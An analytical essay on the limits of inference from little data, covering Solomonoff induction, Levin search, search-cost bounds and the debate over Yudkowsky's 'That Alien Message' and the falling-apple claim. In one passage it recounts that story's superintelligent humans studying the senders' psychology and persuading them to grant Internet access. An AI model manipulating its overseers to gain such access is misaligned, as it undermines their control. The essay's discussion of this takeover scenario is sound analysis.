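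Correlation can also take a less tidy form. Suppose there is an even chance that the makers copied an older stack the reasoner knows well, in which case it gets each choice right 99.9 percent of the time. If they did not copy it, the reasoner gets each choice right 80.1 percent of the time. Its accuracy on a single choice is still 90 percent overall. But its chance of getting all 200 right is now about 41 percent, nearly all of it from the case where the makers copied. The average number of mistakes is the same as before, 20, but now they mostly occur together, and this helps a reasoner that gains nothing from a nearly correct design. (It also means that a mistaken belief about whom the makers copied would ruin a large part of the design at once.)

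Multiplying many small uncertainties can therefore give a far too pessimistic estimate if the choices have a common cause. The calculation that goes from 90 percent to 7 in 10 billion is arithmetically correct, but it assumes that the choices are independent, which the history of protocols often contradicts. Assigned numbers such as ports and type codes are closer to independent than most choices, though, since the port number for mail doesn't restrict the code for TCP.

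In his experiments with English, Shannon generated text by drawing symbols at random. When every letter was equally likely, the result was gibberish. When he drew whole words, each with the probability that it follows the previous word in English, the output included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which could occur in a real sentence. A reasoner with good statistics about protocols could similarly write a specification that an engineer would find plausible. But writing a plausible specification is different from reproducing an existing one, and Shannon's method would almost never generate a particular sentence that somebody else had written.

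### Simplicity as a prior

The reasoner in these examples took its probabilities from experience. A defender of inference from nothing needs a prior that doesn't depend on experience, and the usual candidate is simplicity. One can measure an object's simplicity by its description length, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a billion zeros has a very short description, because a program only has to print a zero a billion times. A string of a billion coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so its description length is about a billion bits.

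Around 1960, Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction. If a general-purpose computer is fed a program made of coin flips, the chance that the flips spell out one particular program of length L bits is 2^-L, so each additional bit halves it. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the prior probability of a string of data as the sum of these chances over every program whose output begins with that string. Solomonoff induction starts with all programs, discards those whose output doesn't match the data so far, and uses the rest to predict the next bit, giving the shortest the most weight. This is Bayesian updating with every computable hypothesis included. No computer can carry it out exactly, and even approximations can take enormous amounts of computation, but it shows what a preference for simplicity could ideally achieve.

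How well the method works depends on the data stream. Suppose a k-bit program generates the stream with no randomness. At each step, the method gives some probability to the wrong next bit. Over the entire stream, however long it is, these probabilities add up to at most k × ln 2 plus a constant, or roughly 0.69k. For a 1,000-bit program, this is equivalent to at most about 693 mistakes.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains why. The true program has a prior weight of about 2^-k, so the method must give the complete stream at least that much probability. The stream's probability is the product of the probabilities the method gave to each correct bit as it arrived, so the method can't keep giving correct bits low probabilities without pushing the product below 2^-k. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and gives the bound. The same argument works for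 any prior, with ln(1/w) in place of k × ln 2, where w is the prior weight of the truth.

A method with no specific knowledge of its subject will eventually predict any computable stream nearly perfectly, and the number of mistakes it makes depends only on how complicated the source is. If the source is partly random, a similar bound holds for the gap between the method's probabilities and the true ones. For example, the method will learn that a coin is fair, but it cannot predict individual tosses.

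### What the error bound does not cover

Before it receives any data, a reasoner working on the strangers' network cannot use the bound. The bound limits the total number of mistakes over a stream in which the reasoner sees the correct bit after each prediction, and a reasoner with one attempt has no such stream. It has only the prior, which gives a design with a 500-bit description a probability of roughly 2^-500. The prior's preference for simplicity would help with some choices, such as aligning the fields in a regular way, but not with a code like the 1101011110001000 that Postel's specification assigns to Secret, which has no obvious description shorter than itself.

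Description length also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a program that translates one into the other. This difference hardly matters over a long stream, but a translator can easily be longer than the whole description of a protocol, so the choice of language could decide which candidate design counts as simplest. A language with a built-in command for TCP/IP would give TCP/IP a very short description, but only someone who had already seen TCP/IP would design such a language.

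When there is a stream, the bound applies only to predictions of that stream. Suppose a reasoner receives weather readings for a thousand years, and two programs produce identical readings, but one describes a world where strangers run mail on port 25 and the other a world where they use port 24. Every reading multiplies the weights of both programs by the same factor, so the ratio between the weights never changes. The reasoner may predict the weather perfectly and still learn nothing about the port. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* makes the related point, in the method's favour, that it can predict well without ever identifying the true hypothesis. But a reasoner trying to infer the strangers' network needs to identify that hypothesis.

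Even in a recording of the right network's traffic, most of the bits are not protocol. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) studies prediction when only some of the bits matter. Its example is a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but the standard bound is small only if the films and the rule together have a short description, and the films are too complex for that. Network traffic is similar, since simple headers surround the contents of people's mail.

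The guarantees are weaker for the selected bits alone. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that for some computable patterns the total error on the patterned bits grows without bound, although very slowly in their example. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but the bound they proved on it grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern. That bound is much smaller when a program that runs within a fixed time computes each label from its input, as in the film example. A very strong reasoner listening to traffic would therefore probably learn the regular parts of the headers, but the classic bound does not directly give the number of mistakes it would make.

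### Whether short laws of physics are enough

The most ambitious argument for inference without experiment starts from physics. The known laws are short and everything in the world obeys them, so a reasoner that knew the laws could supposedly derive everything else, including the strangers' network.

Hutter (2009) guessed in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that a program simulating gravity and the standard model of particle physics would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and that the shortest version might need only a tenth of that. He called the figures a rule of thumb, and nobody has written the program. But even the larger figure is less than the size of a modest digital photograph, so an ideal reasoner could plausibly learn the basic laws of physics from much less data than physicists have used.

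Knowing the laws of physics is not enough to know about a particular machine. Hutter points out that a complete theory also needs initial conditions, the outcomes of random events, and the observer's location and perceptual abilities. He shows why location matters with the string formed by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). A very short program generates this string, and every finite string occurs somewhere in it, including the full specification of every protocol that anyone will ever write. But stating where a given specification occurs takes about as many bits as the specification itself, so a theory that only generates the string can't predict anything.

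Physics does much better than this, and specifying a location within it may take few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so a 75-bit index picks out the Sun. Three more bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 pick out one person among seven billion. Similarly, 35 bits would pick out one machine among 34 billion. Specifying the star, the planet and the machine then takes 113 bits, fewer than the 160 bits of an IPv4 header. A defender of the strong view can fairly say that these bits are negligible compared with those needed to specify the laws, and that any reasoner with a little evidence about its location already has many of them.

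However, an index is useful only with the list it refers to, and quantum mechanics makes it doubtful that the laws alone could produce that list. On the usual view, the laws give only the probabilities of individual quantum events. A simulation from the big bang onwards would generate some possible history, with different stars and planets, and Vint Cerf would probably never exist in it. To get the actual history, one must add the outcomes of the random events, and Hutter acknowledges that these add "huge additive constants" to otherwise short theories. He also mentions computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that a short program generates the apparent randomness. Finding that program would make the argument from short laws much stronger, but so far the proposal is speculation.

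Tegmark offers a way to keep the universe simple without such a program. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome occurs, and the state of the universe is a combination of all the resulting histories. In one history the Earth forms here, and in another a metre further north. Describing the whole combination may take almost no information beyond the laws and a simple beginning. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* disputes this, partly because black hole evaporation may be inconsistent with it.

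The reasoner wants to know about a network in one particular history, so its problem is much the same whoever is right. Tegmark imagines an experimenter who measures the spins of n atoms, each equally likely to come out up or down. The combination of all outcomes is as simple as the state before the experiment, but describing the one record she sees takes n bits. If quantum states instead collapse to a single outcome, each measurement adds one bit to the information in the universe as a whole. In both cases, she has to look at her record to find out what it contains.

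A defender can correctly reply that most of these random events have nothing to do with the network, so the reasoner is missing far fewer bits. It never lacks more bits than it would take to write out the specification, which is at most 125 bytes for a protocol with a thousand binary choices. The reasoner's knowledge of physics and engineering reduces the number of missing bits further.

But those bytes have to carry information about the protocol. A reasoner on the makers' own planet already has most of the bits that locate the star and the planet, since nearly everything it observes depends on them. Far fewer things depend on a mail server's port number. Specifying the port takes at most sixteen bits, and a terabyte of weather records would supply none of them unless something in the records was correlated with the port.

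## What a strong reasoner could draw from a little evidence

Yudkowsky, who makes the best-known case for strong inference, agrees that uncorrelated data are useless and that each bit of data supports only a limited amount of inference. He argues in *That Alien Message* that these limits are far above anything people achieve. Even the power of a supernova is bounded, he writes, so people are wrong to assume that a bound must be modest.

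His story illustrates the argument with a very able civilisation that receives a small amount of data. It describes, step by step, what he thinks good reasoners would do with that data, but because it is fiction, it can't show how much they could really learn from it.

### What the civilisation works out

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by today's scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change. Every 1.005 seconds, another star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The stars are at very different distances, yet the light from these changes reaches Earth in an orderly sequence. People record each change as a binary digit.

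The first 32 digits differ from the next 32 in only seven places, whereas two random groups would differ in about sixteen. The message is therefore highly redundant and seems to come in groups of 32. Some 8-digit patterns are more common than others, but only when each group is split into four equal parts. After about five hours, the sequence begins to repeat approximately, starting at the 16,385th digit, where the 513th group begins. This suggests a grid with 512 cells in each row, with each row resembling the one before.

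The researchers then ask what number each 8-digit pattern stands for. They find a regular but unfamiliar code, running from −64 to 191, that makes neighbouring cells as similar as possible on average. They can recover this arbitrary convention without help from the people who chose it because neighbouring parts of a picture tend to be alike, and a wrong code would make them less so. The test can reveal the order of the codes but not which of them means zero, because adding 64 to every number would leave all the differences between neighbours unchanged. Yudkowsky does not mention this limit.

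The stars stop after 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 digits, or about seven weeks. That is half a megabyte, less than most phone photos. After years of work, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, where three dimensions behave differently from the other two. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step under a fixed rule. People show gifted students only the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the remaining 224, to guard against theories that fit only the data they were built on.

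A second grid arrives from the stars ten years later. Its first 128 digits fit the five-dimensional theory if the objects have moved slightly, and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. The third grid contains the first information about acceleration and leads to a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

A brilliant civilisation thought about the first grid for ten years without determining which theory was right, then settled the question with about two minutes of new data. Without the theories, nobody would have known what the new digits meant, but all of the civilisation's successes began with data from the senders' world.

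The humans in the story discover the senders' network protocols after getting Internet access, rather than deducing them from the stars. Much later, the senders explain how to signal back. The humans study the senders' psychology and persuade them to provide Internet access. Discovering the protocols then takes five minutes of the senders' time. Three of the senders' days last half a billion human years, so if their days have 1,440 minutes, as ours do, five minutes is nearly 600,000 years. The humans are connected to the network throughout that time, so they can record its traffic and presumably send test messages, though Yudkowsky gives no details of how they discover the protocols.

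### Three frames of a falling apple

In the story's most disputed passage, Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, and near the Earth's surface its predictions are almost identical to Newton's. He adds that the superintelligence might still favour Newton's theory, and that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

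*Changing the Definition of Science* (2008) sets out the steps. The reasoner sees that the distance an object falls grows with the square of the time, invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws. It notices that Newtonian gravity acts across empty space, and looks for a theory in which influences pass from each place to the next. This leads it to try a universal speed limit, and eventually to regard general relativity as possibly worth testing.

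Two frames show only how far the apple moved between them, so the reasoner needs a third to see whether its speed changed. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame falls 5.4 millimetres before the second and another 16.3 before the third. But any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the reasoner would need at least a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant.

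The computational physicist titotal takes the claim to mean that a reasoner would assign Newtonian gravity a high probability after seeing three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after seeing one frame each of an apple and some grass. He assumes that the reasoner has all the mathematics it needs and that it can decode the image file, though the second assumption is open to dispute.

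He accepts that a strong reasoner would learn a great deal from the first frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move farther across the image than points near its edge. Some markings disappear at one side while new ones appear at the other, and nothing outside the red area changes in this way. From these changes, the reasoner could infer a solid object in three-dimensional space. Later frames add less and less, because a reasoner that has watched the apple accelerate steadily for 2,000 frames learns almost nothing from the next one.

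In his view, the reasoner cannot find out why the apple accelerates. The camera might be in a spaceship whose engine is running. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, or objects might just speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation is that masses attract each other. To apply it here, the reasoner must suppose that there is an unseen body with about 10^25 times the apple's mass, whose centre is millions of times farther away than anything in the picture. Although this seems natural to people who know about planets, a reasoner who has seen only the apple has simpler explanations available.

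Film of two falling apples would, if anything, count against Newton's law of gravity, since they fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, titotal calculates an attraction of about two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. He says the attraction would move the apples by about the width of an atom in ten seconds, but he seems to have forgotten to divide the force by the mass. The correct distance is a little over a nanometre, which is still much too small for a webcam to detect.

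The frames also give no evidence that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Over a fall of one metre, gravity's strength changes by about three parts in ten million, so an inverse-cube law or a constant force would look the same on film. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. One of the observations that distinguished them was that starlight grazing the sun bends by about 1/2,000 of a degree. At the end of his analysis, titotal reveals that both his example pictures are computer graphics, made by software that used neither theory.

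### How much the replies rescue

Some readers replied that titotal should not have treated Newton's theory as the default. They argued that a falling apple fits Newton's and Einstein's theories equally well, so the choice depends on which is simpler, and a mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's equation about as simple as Newton's. Titotal answered that a program to simulate the apple would need only a constant downward acceleration, not either theory. One critic objected that a law can be simple to state even when it is hard to compute.

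In the end, titotal agreed that general relativity could be the simplest choice for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism. His critic agreed that the theory is much more natural given such evidence, and had not been defending the three-frame claim. So their remaining disagreement was largely about what the reasoner knows besides the three frames.

Yudkowsky tried to answer the general form of titotal's objection years earlier. In *Einstein's Speed* he imagines an Earth where scientists reach Einstein's equations only after adding many separate corrections to older ones. Its inhabitants insist that even a perfect reasoner could not have found the equations from Mercury's orbit alone, because many makeshift theories would fit that orbit too. Yudkowsky has a point, since a theory can stand out from its rivals by being much simpler. But simplicity helps only where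 the truth is simpler than the alternatives, and port 25 is no simpler than port 24.

Another reply treats the existence of the picture as evidence. Apples, grass and cameras need stable matter with a complicated chemistry, and very few possible laws of physics allow that. A reasoner could therefore look for laws that would produce a world containing photographers, not just laws that make a red patch move down a screen. titotal's computer graphics are meant to block this inference, because the reasoner cannot tell whether the apple is real. A defender can answer that whoever drew the apple had probably seen one. This argument seems to deserve more attention than it got, although the reasoner would have to work out which laws lead to life, and nobody knows how to do that.

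Readers also pointed out that the laws of physics take up less space than a picture, as Hutter's estimate suggests. The reasoner must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple. One reader thought this might take a megabyte, but nobody did the calculation.

The amount of data is probably not the obstacle. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky notes that raising one of 100 million hypotheses above 50 percent takes at least 27 bits of evidence. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 binary digits per pixel, contains more than seven million digits. But those digits help only if the rival hypotheses predict different ones. For example, sunlight contains detailed evidence about atoms, spread over thousands of narrow bands of colour, but a webcam loses most of it by recording only three numbers per pixel.

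Yudkowsky's claim is plausible if having a hypothesis under consideration only means having thought of it. A superintelligence that worked through simple mathematical laws could well come across general relativity, and he himself stresses that mathematicians invented curved geometry before Einstein had a use for it. But on this reading, the apple contributes very little. If the claim is that three frames give good grounds for believing the theory, titotal's objections are convincing. A reasoner trying to infer a protocol likewise gains very little from having the right answer under consideration unless it can also pick it out.

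The LessWrong user SforSingularity (2009), in *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, tried to support Yudkowsky's claim by pointing to a program by Schmidt and Lipson at Cornell University that found physical laws in measurements of moving objects. Another user, SilasBarta, replied that the researchers had done most of the work themselves. They gave the program positions and velocities instead of video, chose heavy objects so that air resistance hardly mattered, and told it to look for quantities that stay constant. He compared this to supplying 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and admiring the machine for finding the last one. Yudkowsky called the program "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it did not support his claim.

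SforSingularity still thought the result should raise one's estimate of what a superintelligence could do, because the program had found in hours what might take a person years by hand. That is a fair point about speed. SilasBarta's complaint applies to protocols too, because it is easy to give a reasoner most of the answer without noticing. The earlier count of 5 × 10^20 combinations for the strangers' network included such help openly, by assuming that the reasoner already knew all twelve IPv4 fields with their widths and meanings.

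### What hands-on experience supplies

The apple dispute is about learning the laws of nature. In *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, Thane Ruthenis argues more generally against the belief that some skills can come only from practice. He treats a skill as a collection of heuristics, each of the form "in this environment, with this goal, this action tends to work." To find the right action, a reasoner must know the goal and how the environment works. Ruthenis argues that it does not also need trials, because they can teach nothing new to a reasoner that already knows how the environment works.

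The data-processing inequality supports him here, as long as the results of the trials follow from facts the reasoner already has. In his example, someone who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe can see, without first playing random games, that the centre square is a good opening move because it keeps the most options open.

He says people believe otherwise because practice is often the easiest way to learn how an environment works, and because human brains are better at quick intuition than at long chains of abstract reasoning. A superintelligence would have far more capacity for abstract reasoning, so he expects it to succeed on the first attempt in fields where people need many, possibly including nanotechnology.

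One commenter called this a straw man, because people who insist on experiments usually argue that nobody fully understands the environment, not that practice is necessary even when someone does. Ruthenis admitted that he should have explained how a reasoner learns about a structure it cannot see. He suggested that engineers could build a rocket that works the first time by learning the relevant physics from small experiments, including some that have nothing to do with rockets. They don't do this because it would cost too much. This is a reasonable answer, but it only replaces the test flights with other experiments.

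Another commenter argued that no intelligence could expertly play an unfamiliar pinball table with worn bumpers and an uneven surface on the first attempt, given only a photograph. But it would not need thousands of practice games, because a few well-chosen shots or a scan with good sensors would reveal the irregularities. Ruthenis took the point about sensors as agreement with his main thesis that experience is useful only for the information it provides, and that a reasoner can sometimes get the same information elsewhere.

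He also thinks the pinball table is a poor model for nanotechnology. The laws of physics are much simpler than the dents in a table, and everything that happens provides some evidence about them. He cites AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from existing data, which suggests that the data contained the answer before anyone could extract it. Much of that data was protein structures measured in laboratories. He says he is making an informal judgement when he extends this argument to nanotechnology.

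A protocol is more like the pinball table. An engineer with the complete TCP specification can work out what to send without practising, at least if the other computers follow the specification. In the strangers' case, the specification is the knowledge of the environment that Ruthenis assumes the reasoner already has. His argument therefore correctly implies that a reasoner with the specification needs no practice, but it doesn't explain how the reasoner could get the specification.

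A reasoner can find clues to a protocol in the other work of the people who made it. They also designed processors, wrote other software and argued in meetings, and their habits show up in all of it. The pinball table offers less help, because a dent in it affects almost nothing except the balls that roll over it.

### What the makers' other work reveals

Suppose the reasoner runs on a computer that the strangers built, but has no network connection and no documents about networks. By examining the processor, it can learn that memory is divided into bytes of eight binary digits and that the instructions handle numbers of 8, 16, 32 or 64. It would reasonably expect header fields of the same sizes. For IPv4 this would work well, since eight of the twelve fixed fields have 8, 16 or 32 digits. The other four form pairs that fill 8 and 16. (The 32-digit groups and 8-digit subgroups in Yudkowsky's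 story are probably the habits of a programmer on Earth, too.)

The reasoner would also have grounds to expect layers in a network, because its own software has them. A program that saves a file sends a request to the operating system, which passes it to the driver that controls that particular disk. Engineers who divide the work this way for disks would probably do the same for networks. But the reasoner couldn't tell from this where the boundaries between network layers are, and the Internet's own designers moved the one between TCP and IP.

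Evidence from hardware can also mislead. Many of the computers on the network where engineers developed TCP were PDP-10s, which handled numbers in 36-bit words. A reasoner that had seen only a PDP-10 might have predicted 36-bit addresses. Most of today's processors would mislead it about byte order, because they store the less significant byte of a 16-bit number first, while TCP sends the more significant byte first. A reasoner that copied its processor's order would send port 25 as the byte 25 followed by the byte 0, and the receiver would read this as port 6,400.

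Some hardware reveals much more. Many network cards compute TCP checksums themselves, so the positions of the relevant fields are built into their circuits or internal software. A reasoner that examined such a card would learn a large part of the format, but this would be direct evidence, because the card is a component of the target.

The strangers' ordinary writing would help a reasoner guess the commands that their mail servers use. On the Internet, the original mail commands are four-letter English words or abbreviations, such as MAIL, DATA and QUIT. A reasoner that knew English and had noticed that the makers' other software favored four-letter commands might even guess that the opening greeting is HELO. It would have more trouble guessing the number 250, which the server sends to accept a command.

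A large collection of writing would probably also contain reports about the network. If one customer complains that an Internet provider blocks mail on port 25, the reasoner learns all sixteen bits of the port number at once. This uses a small amount of evidence efficiently, but the reasoner has found the number in a fragment of documentation rather than inferred it from anything else. The human text used to train AI systems includes the Internet's specifications many times over, so their knowledge of TCP is not evidence that anyone could deduce it.

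The most informative indirect evidence is usually another protocol by the same group. IPv6, the successor to IPv4, shows how much a reasoner could infer from such evidence. Suppose the reasoner knows IPv4 and everything that runs on it, has never seen IPv6, and assumes that the designers changed as little as possible.

| Feature | IPv4 | IPv6 | Would copying IPv4 work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version field | First, four digits | First, four digits | Yes |
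| Order of addresses | Source, then destination | Source, then destination | Yes |
| Number that identifies TCP | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Port for mail servers | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| Length of an address | 32 digits | 128 digits | No |
| Header checksum | Present | Absent | No |
| What the length field counts | The header and everything after it | Only what follows the main header | No |
| Limit on circulation and protocol number | Limit first | Protocol number first | No |
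| Type code in an Ethernet frame | 2,048 | 34,525 | No |

Copying gets several arbitrary conventions right that engineering insight could not have supplied. One is the source-first order, which five other stacks would have led the reasoner to reject. Engineering insight can correct some of copying's mistakes. A reasoner that knew IPv4 was running out of addresses would expect longer addresses, and it might suspect that the header checksum had been dropped, because other layers also check for damage. But it would have little reason to expect two neighbouring fields to swap places.

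Neither approach gives the Ethernet type code. If the reasoner put a valid IPv6 packet in a frame with type code 2,048, the receiving computer would pass it to its IPv4 software, which would find the wrong version number and discard it.

The strangers' network is harder because the reasoner has no earlier version to copy. Of the 68.8 bits it lacks there, the makers' computers could supply about 15 by backing up the earlier assumptions about the order of the fields. The habits of the people who assign numbers could supply nine more for the port, and perhaps four for the protocol number by narrowing it to the first sixteen. Together these make nearly 28 bits, enough to single out one hypothesis in 100 million. With every type code still possible, about 2.3 trillion combinations would remain, and the reasoner's program can try only one.

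## What the search would cost in computation

A reasoner working from data faces two limits. The data may not determine the answer, in which case no amount of computation helps. Even if it does, finding the answer may take more computation than any machine could perform.

The strangers' network is a clear case of the first limit. A computer that generated a billion candidates a second would take more than 15,000 years to list all 5 × 10^20 combinations of the four unknowns, but a million such computers would finish in about six days. The reasoner would then have a complete list but could not tell which entry was right. A data file can present the same problem. If a file held two weeks of pressure readings, one per second, the reasoner might discover how many bytes each reading takes and how smoothly the readings change, but not whether the sensor measured in kilopascals or pounds per square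 inch.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* illustrates the second limit with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains all the information needed to find the answer. But 200 cities can be visited in about 2 × 10^372 orders, and according to the essay, solving the problem exactly would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. This is true of a program that tries every route, but the best exact programs rule out huge groups of routes at once. They have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, so a problem can be solvable even when it has an enormous number of possible answers.

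### Decoding a picture of unknown format

In June 2022, users of LessWrong argued over whether a reasoner could decode an image file without knowing its format. The argument grew out of Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple. One commenter, an optimist, thought a patient programmer with a good computer could get through the first few steps:

1. Suppose the file has 1,572,864 bytes. The values nearly repeat every three bytes, and again every 1,024 groups of three. This suggests a grid of 1,024 by 512 cells with three numbers in each.
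2. The three numbers in a cell tend to rise and fall together, and neighbouring cells are more alike than distant ones. The numbers may therefore measure three similar things.
3. The programmer tries many short programs that could produce such a grid. One of them is a ray tracer, which draws a picture by following straight lines from a viewpoint through each cell to shapes in space. Writing one takes geometry but no physics.
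4. The programmer adjusts the shapes until the match stops improving. If a model with three dimensions goes on improving long after a flat one has stopped, that is evidence for three dimensions.

The optimist expected the remaining differences to reveal more. For example, coloured fringes at the edges of objects would contain information about the lens and the light.

A sceptic replied that most image files are not plain grids. Common formats compress the picture, video formats often store only the changes between frames, and many cameras use undocumented, partly encrypted formats. Even in a plain grid with 64 bits per cell, there are 1,953 ways to divide the bits among three channels, 39,711 among four and 595,665 among five. The total for all possible numbers of channels is 2^63, or about 9 × 10^18. The reasoner also doesn't know how many bits a cell has, how long the file's header is,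 or how wide the picture is.

Another participant suggested finding the width by comparing each cell with the one below it, since the correct width should make the differences smallest. This is quick because a picture of 1,280 by 720 cells has 921,600 cells, which form a complete rectangle in only 117 ways. The sceptic objected that the best score does not prove the decoding correct, because a picture and its mirror image score the same. This ambiguity is real but fairly harmless. The sceptic also argued that many pictures must share a score, because there are far more possible pictures than possible scores. This objection is weaker, because the score only has to distinguish between the possible readings of one file.

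The reasoner also often doesn't need to test all 2^63 complete formats, because it can test one part at a time. In most photographs, the leading digit of a colour value usually matches the corresponding digit in the next cell, while the last digit matches only about half the time. If a cell has 64 digits, the reasoner can measure how often each one matches its neighbour. The match rate will fall from the first digit of each colour value to the last and jump where the next value begins, so the reasoner can find the boundaries with 64 measurements instead of 2^63 trials.

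Compression removes much of this help because it works by removing regularities. The optimist admitted that the method might fail on JPEG files, and that some video formats might be harder to decode than everything else combined. In the comments on *Contest*, a decoding puzzle on the same forum, someone who appears to be the sceptic said the objection was about arbitrary files and excluded trivial encodings. The aliens in Yudkowsky's story, by contrast, wanted people to understand their message. Both sides were largely right about the files they had in mind. Protocol headers are closer to the optimist's kind of file, since most are uncompressed and have fields in fixed positions.

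### How far a search through programs gets

A third commenter objected to the step in which the programmer tries short programs until one of them is a ray tracer. A very compact ray tracer takes about 64 bytes. The commenter estimated that if every atom in the universe tested one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, the search would cover only programs up to about 44.6 bytes long.

If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the visible universe tested 10^9 programs a second for 100 billion years (about 3.2 × 10^18 seconds), together they would test 3.2 × 10^107 programs. That is about 2^357, the number of possible programs 357 binary digits, or 44.6 bytes, long. Testing every 64-byte program would take about 4 × 10^46 times as long.

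The commenter also gave a smaller version, which uses the atoms of the Milky Way for 100 years and allows a million atom-seconds per program. That search covers programs of up to about 30 bytes. The larger search has 10^36 times the capacity but reaches programs only 15 bytes longer, because each additional byte multiplies the work by 256.

Self-Aware Systems' *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits* (2014) estimates that the visible universe could have performed at most 10^122 operations since the big bang. Even if testing a program took only one operation, that would be too few to test every possible 51-byte program.

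These figures are a serious problem for the argument from short laws of physics, because a theory that needs little evidence to support it can still be impossible to find by enumeration. Hutter's lower estimate for a program that simulates the known laws was 2,000 bytes, or 16,000 bits, and there are about 10^4,816 programs of that length. One participant in the LessWrong exchange said that a reasoner searching from the shortest hypotheses upwards would find the equations governing light and electrons fairly early. But even if the equations that matter for a photograph took only 1,000 bits, blind search would never reach them.

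The optimist replied that nobody had proposed testing every program. A reasoner would instead consider perhaps a million things that a grid could represent, and improve each model by small adjustments. This reply is reasonable, because moving a sphere slightly closer to its correct position makes the match slightly better. However, the reasoner still needs a source for the million ideas. The commenter who made the estimate pointed out that people developed ray tracers from physics, which they learned from far more evidence than one picture contains. Someone else suggested that a reasoner could favour mathematically elegant ideas, which requires no knowledge of the world. A flat projection of three-dimensional space is plausibly one such idea.

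### Levin's universal search

Some programs never stop, so a search that finishes each program before starting the next can get stuck. In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search method that avoids this. It works on any problem where the reasoner can check a proposed answer, such as finding a program that reproduces a given file.

The search proceeds in rounds. In round k, it runs every program of length L, up to k bits, for 2^(k−L) steps, and checks whatever the programs produce. Short programs therefore get most of the time, but every program eventually gets as much as it needs. (The programs are written in a code in which none is the beginning of another. This keeps the total work in round k to at most 2^k steps.)

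Suppose some program of length L produces the answer, and the check confirms it, within t steps. The search succeeds at the latest in the first round where 2^(k−L) is at least t. In that round, 2^k is less than 2 × 2^L × t. All the rounds so far add up to less than twice 2^k, so the whole search takes fewer than

4 × 2^L × t steps.

If the fastest method for some type of problem is a program of fixed length, Levin's search is slower only by a constant factor, however large the problems become. But that factor doubles with each additional bit in the program. For a 100-bit program that needs a million steps, 2^L × t is about 10^36 steps, which would take a computer performing 10^18 steps a second about 40 billion years.

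The time Levin's search takes to find a program depends on the program's running time as well as its length. In *Challenge*, another LessWrong puzzle, readers must find the short program that generated a file. That program takes nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop, or about 2^39 steps at a billion steps a second. Levin's search would therefore take about as long to find it as to find a program 39 bits longer that finished in a single step.

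Levin's search could not begin on the strangers' network, because the reasoner has nothing to check candidate programs against. A recording of traffic would provide a check, but a complete program for a protocol like TCP would probably take thousands of bits, which is far too long for this method to find.

### Simple contents behind a key

The optimist in the LessWrong exchange gave the example of a file made by encrypting about a million bytes of zeros with AES-256, a standard cipher. The file has a short description, consisting of the cipher, the key and an instruction to write a million zeros. That description probably takes a few thousand bits, while the file has more than eight million. Solomonoff induction would find the pattern because it has unlimited computation, but the file would look random to any practical decoder.

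AES-256 has about 10^77 possible keys. A computer that tested 10^18 keys a second would need around 4 × 10^51 years to try them all. The encryption in the example is weaker because it derives the key from a passphrase of 20 characters, each with 16 possible values. A reasoner that knew this could try every passphrase in two weeks at the same speed.

With a properly random key, the reasoner cannot improve a guess step by step, because a key with 255 of its 256 bits right gives output that looks just as random as the output from a completely wrong key. This is the main difference from the ray-traced picture, where a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct image. Nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut, but decades of public attempts have not produced a practical one.

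A similar barrier protects TCP's starting numbers, which depend partly on a secret key. Enough recorded connections would contain the information needed to determine the key, and anyone who found it could predict the computer's later starting numbers. But if the key has 128 bits and the computer uses a sound method to generate the numbers, trying every key at 10^18 keys per second would take about 11 trillion years.

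Self-Aware Systems concludes that a 500-bit key would be safe from brute-force search even if the entire universe were a quantum computer. This overlooks Grover's algorithm, a quantum method that finds one key among N in roughly √N steps. For a 500-bit key that is about 2^250 steps, well below the universe's estimated 2^405 operations. The number of operations therefore doesn't rule out the search, though it would for a 1,000-bit key.

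### Inferences that depend on earlier ones

Even without search, reasoning takes time. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that a reasoner has to make its inferences in sequence, because each one depends on earlier ones. For example, nobody can learn to exponentiate before learning to multiply. On this view, even a perfectly efficient reasoner would need some minimum number of steps to get from three pictures of an apple to a theory of gravity.

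According to the essay, a superintelligence could skip some of the steps only if it already had their results, or if the steps were unnecessary and the true minimum was lower. This is a reply to defenders of the strong view, who might say that a superintelligence would skip some.

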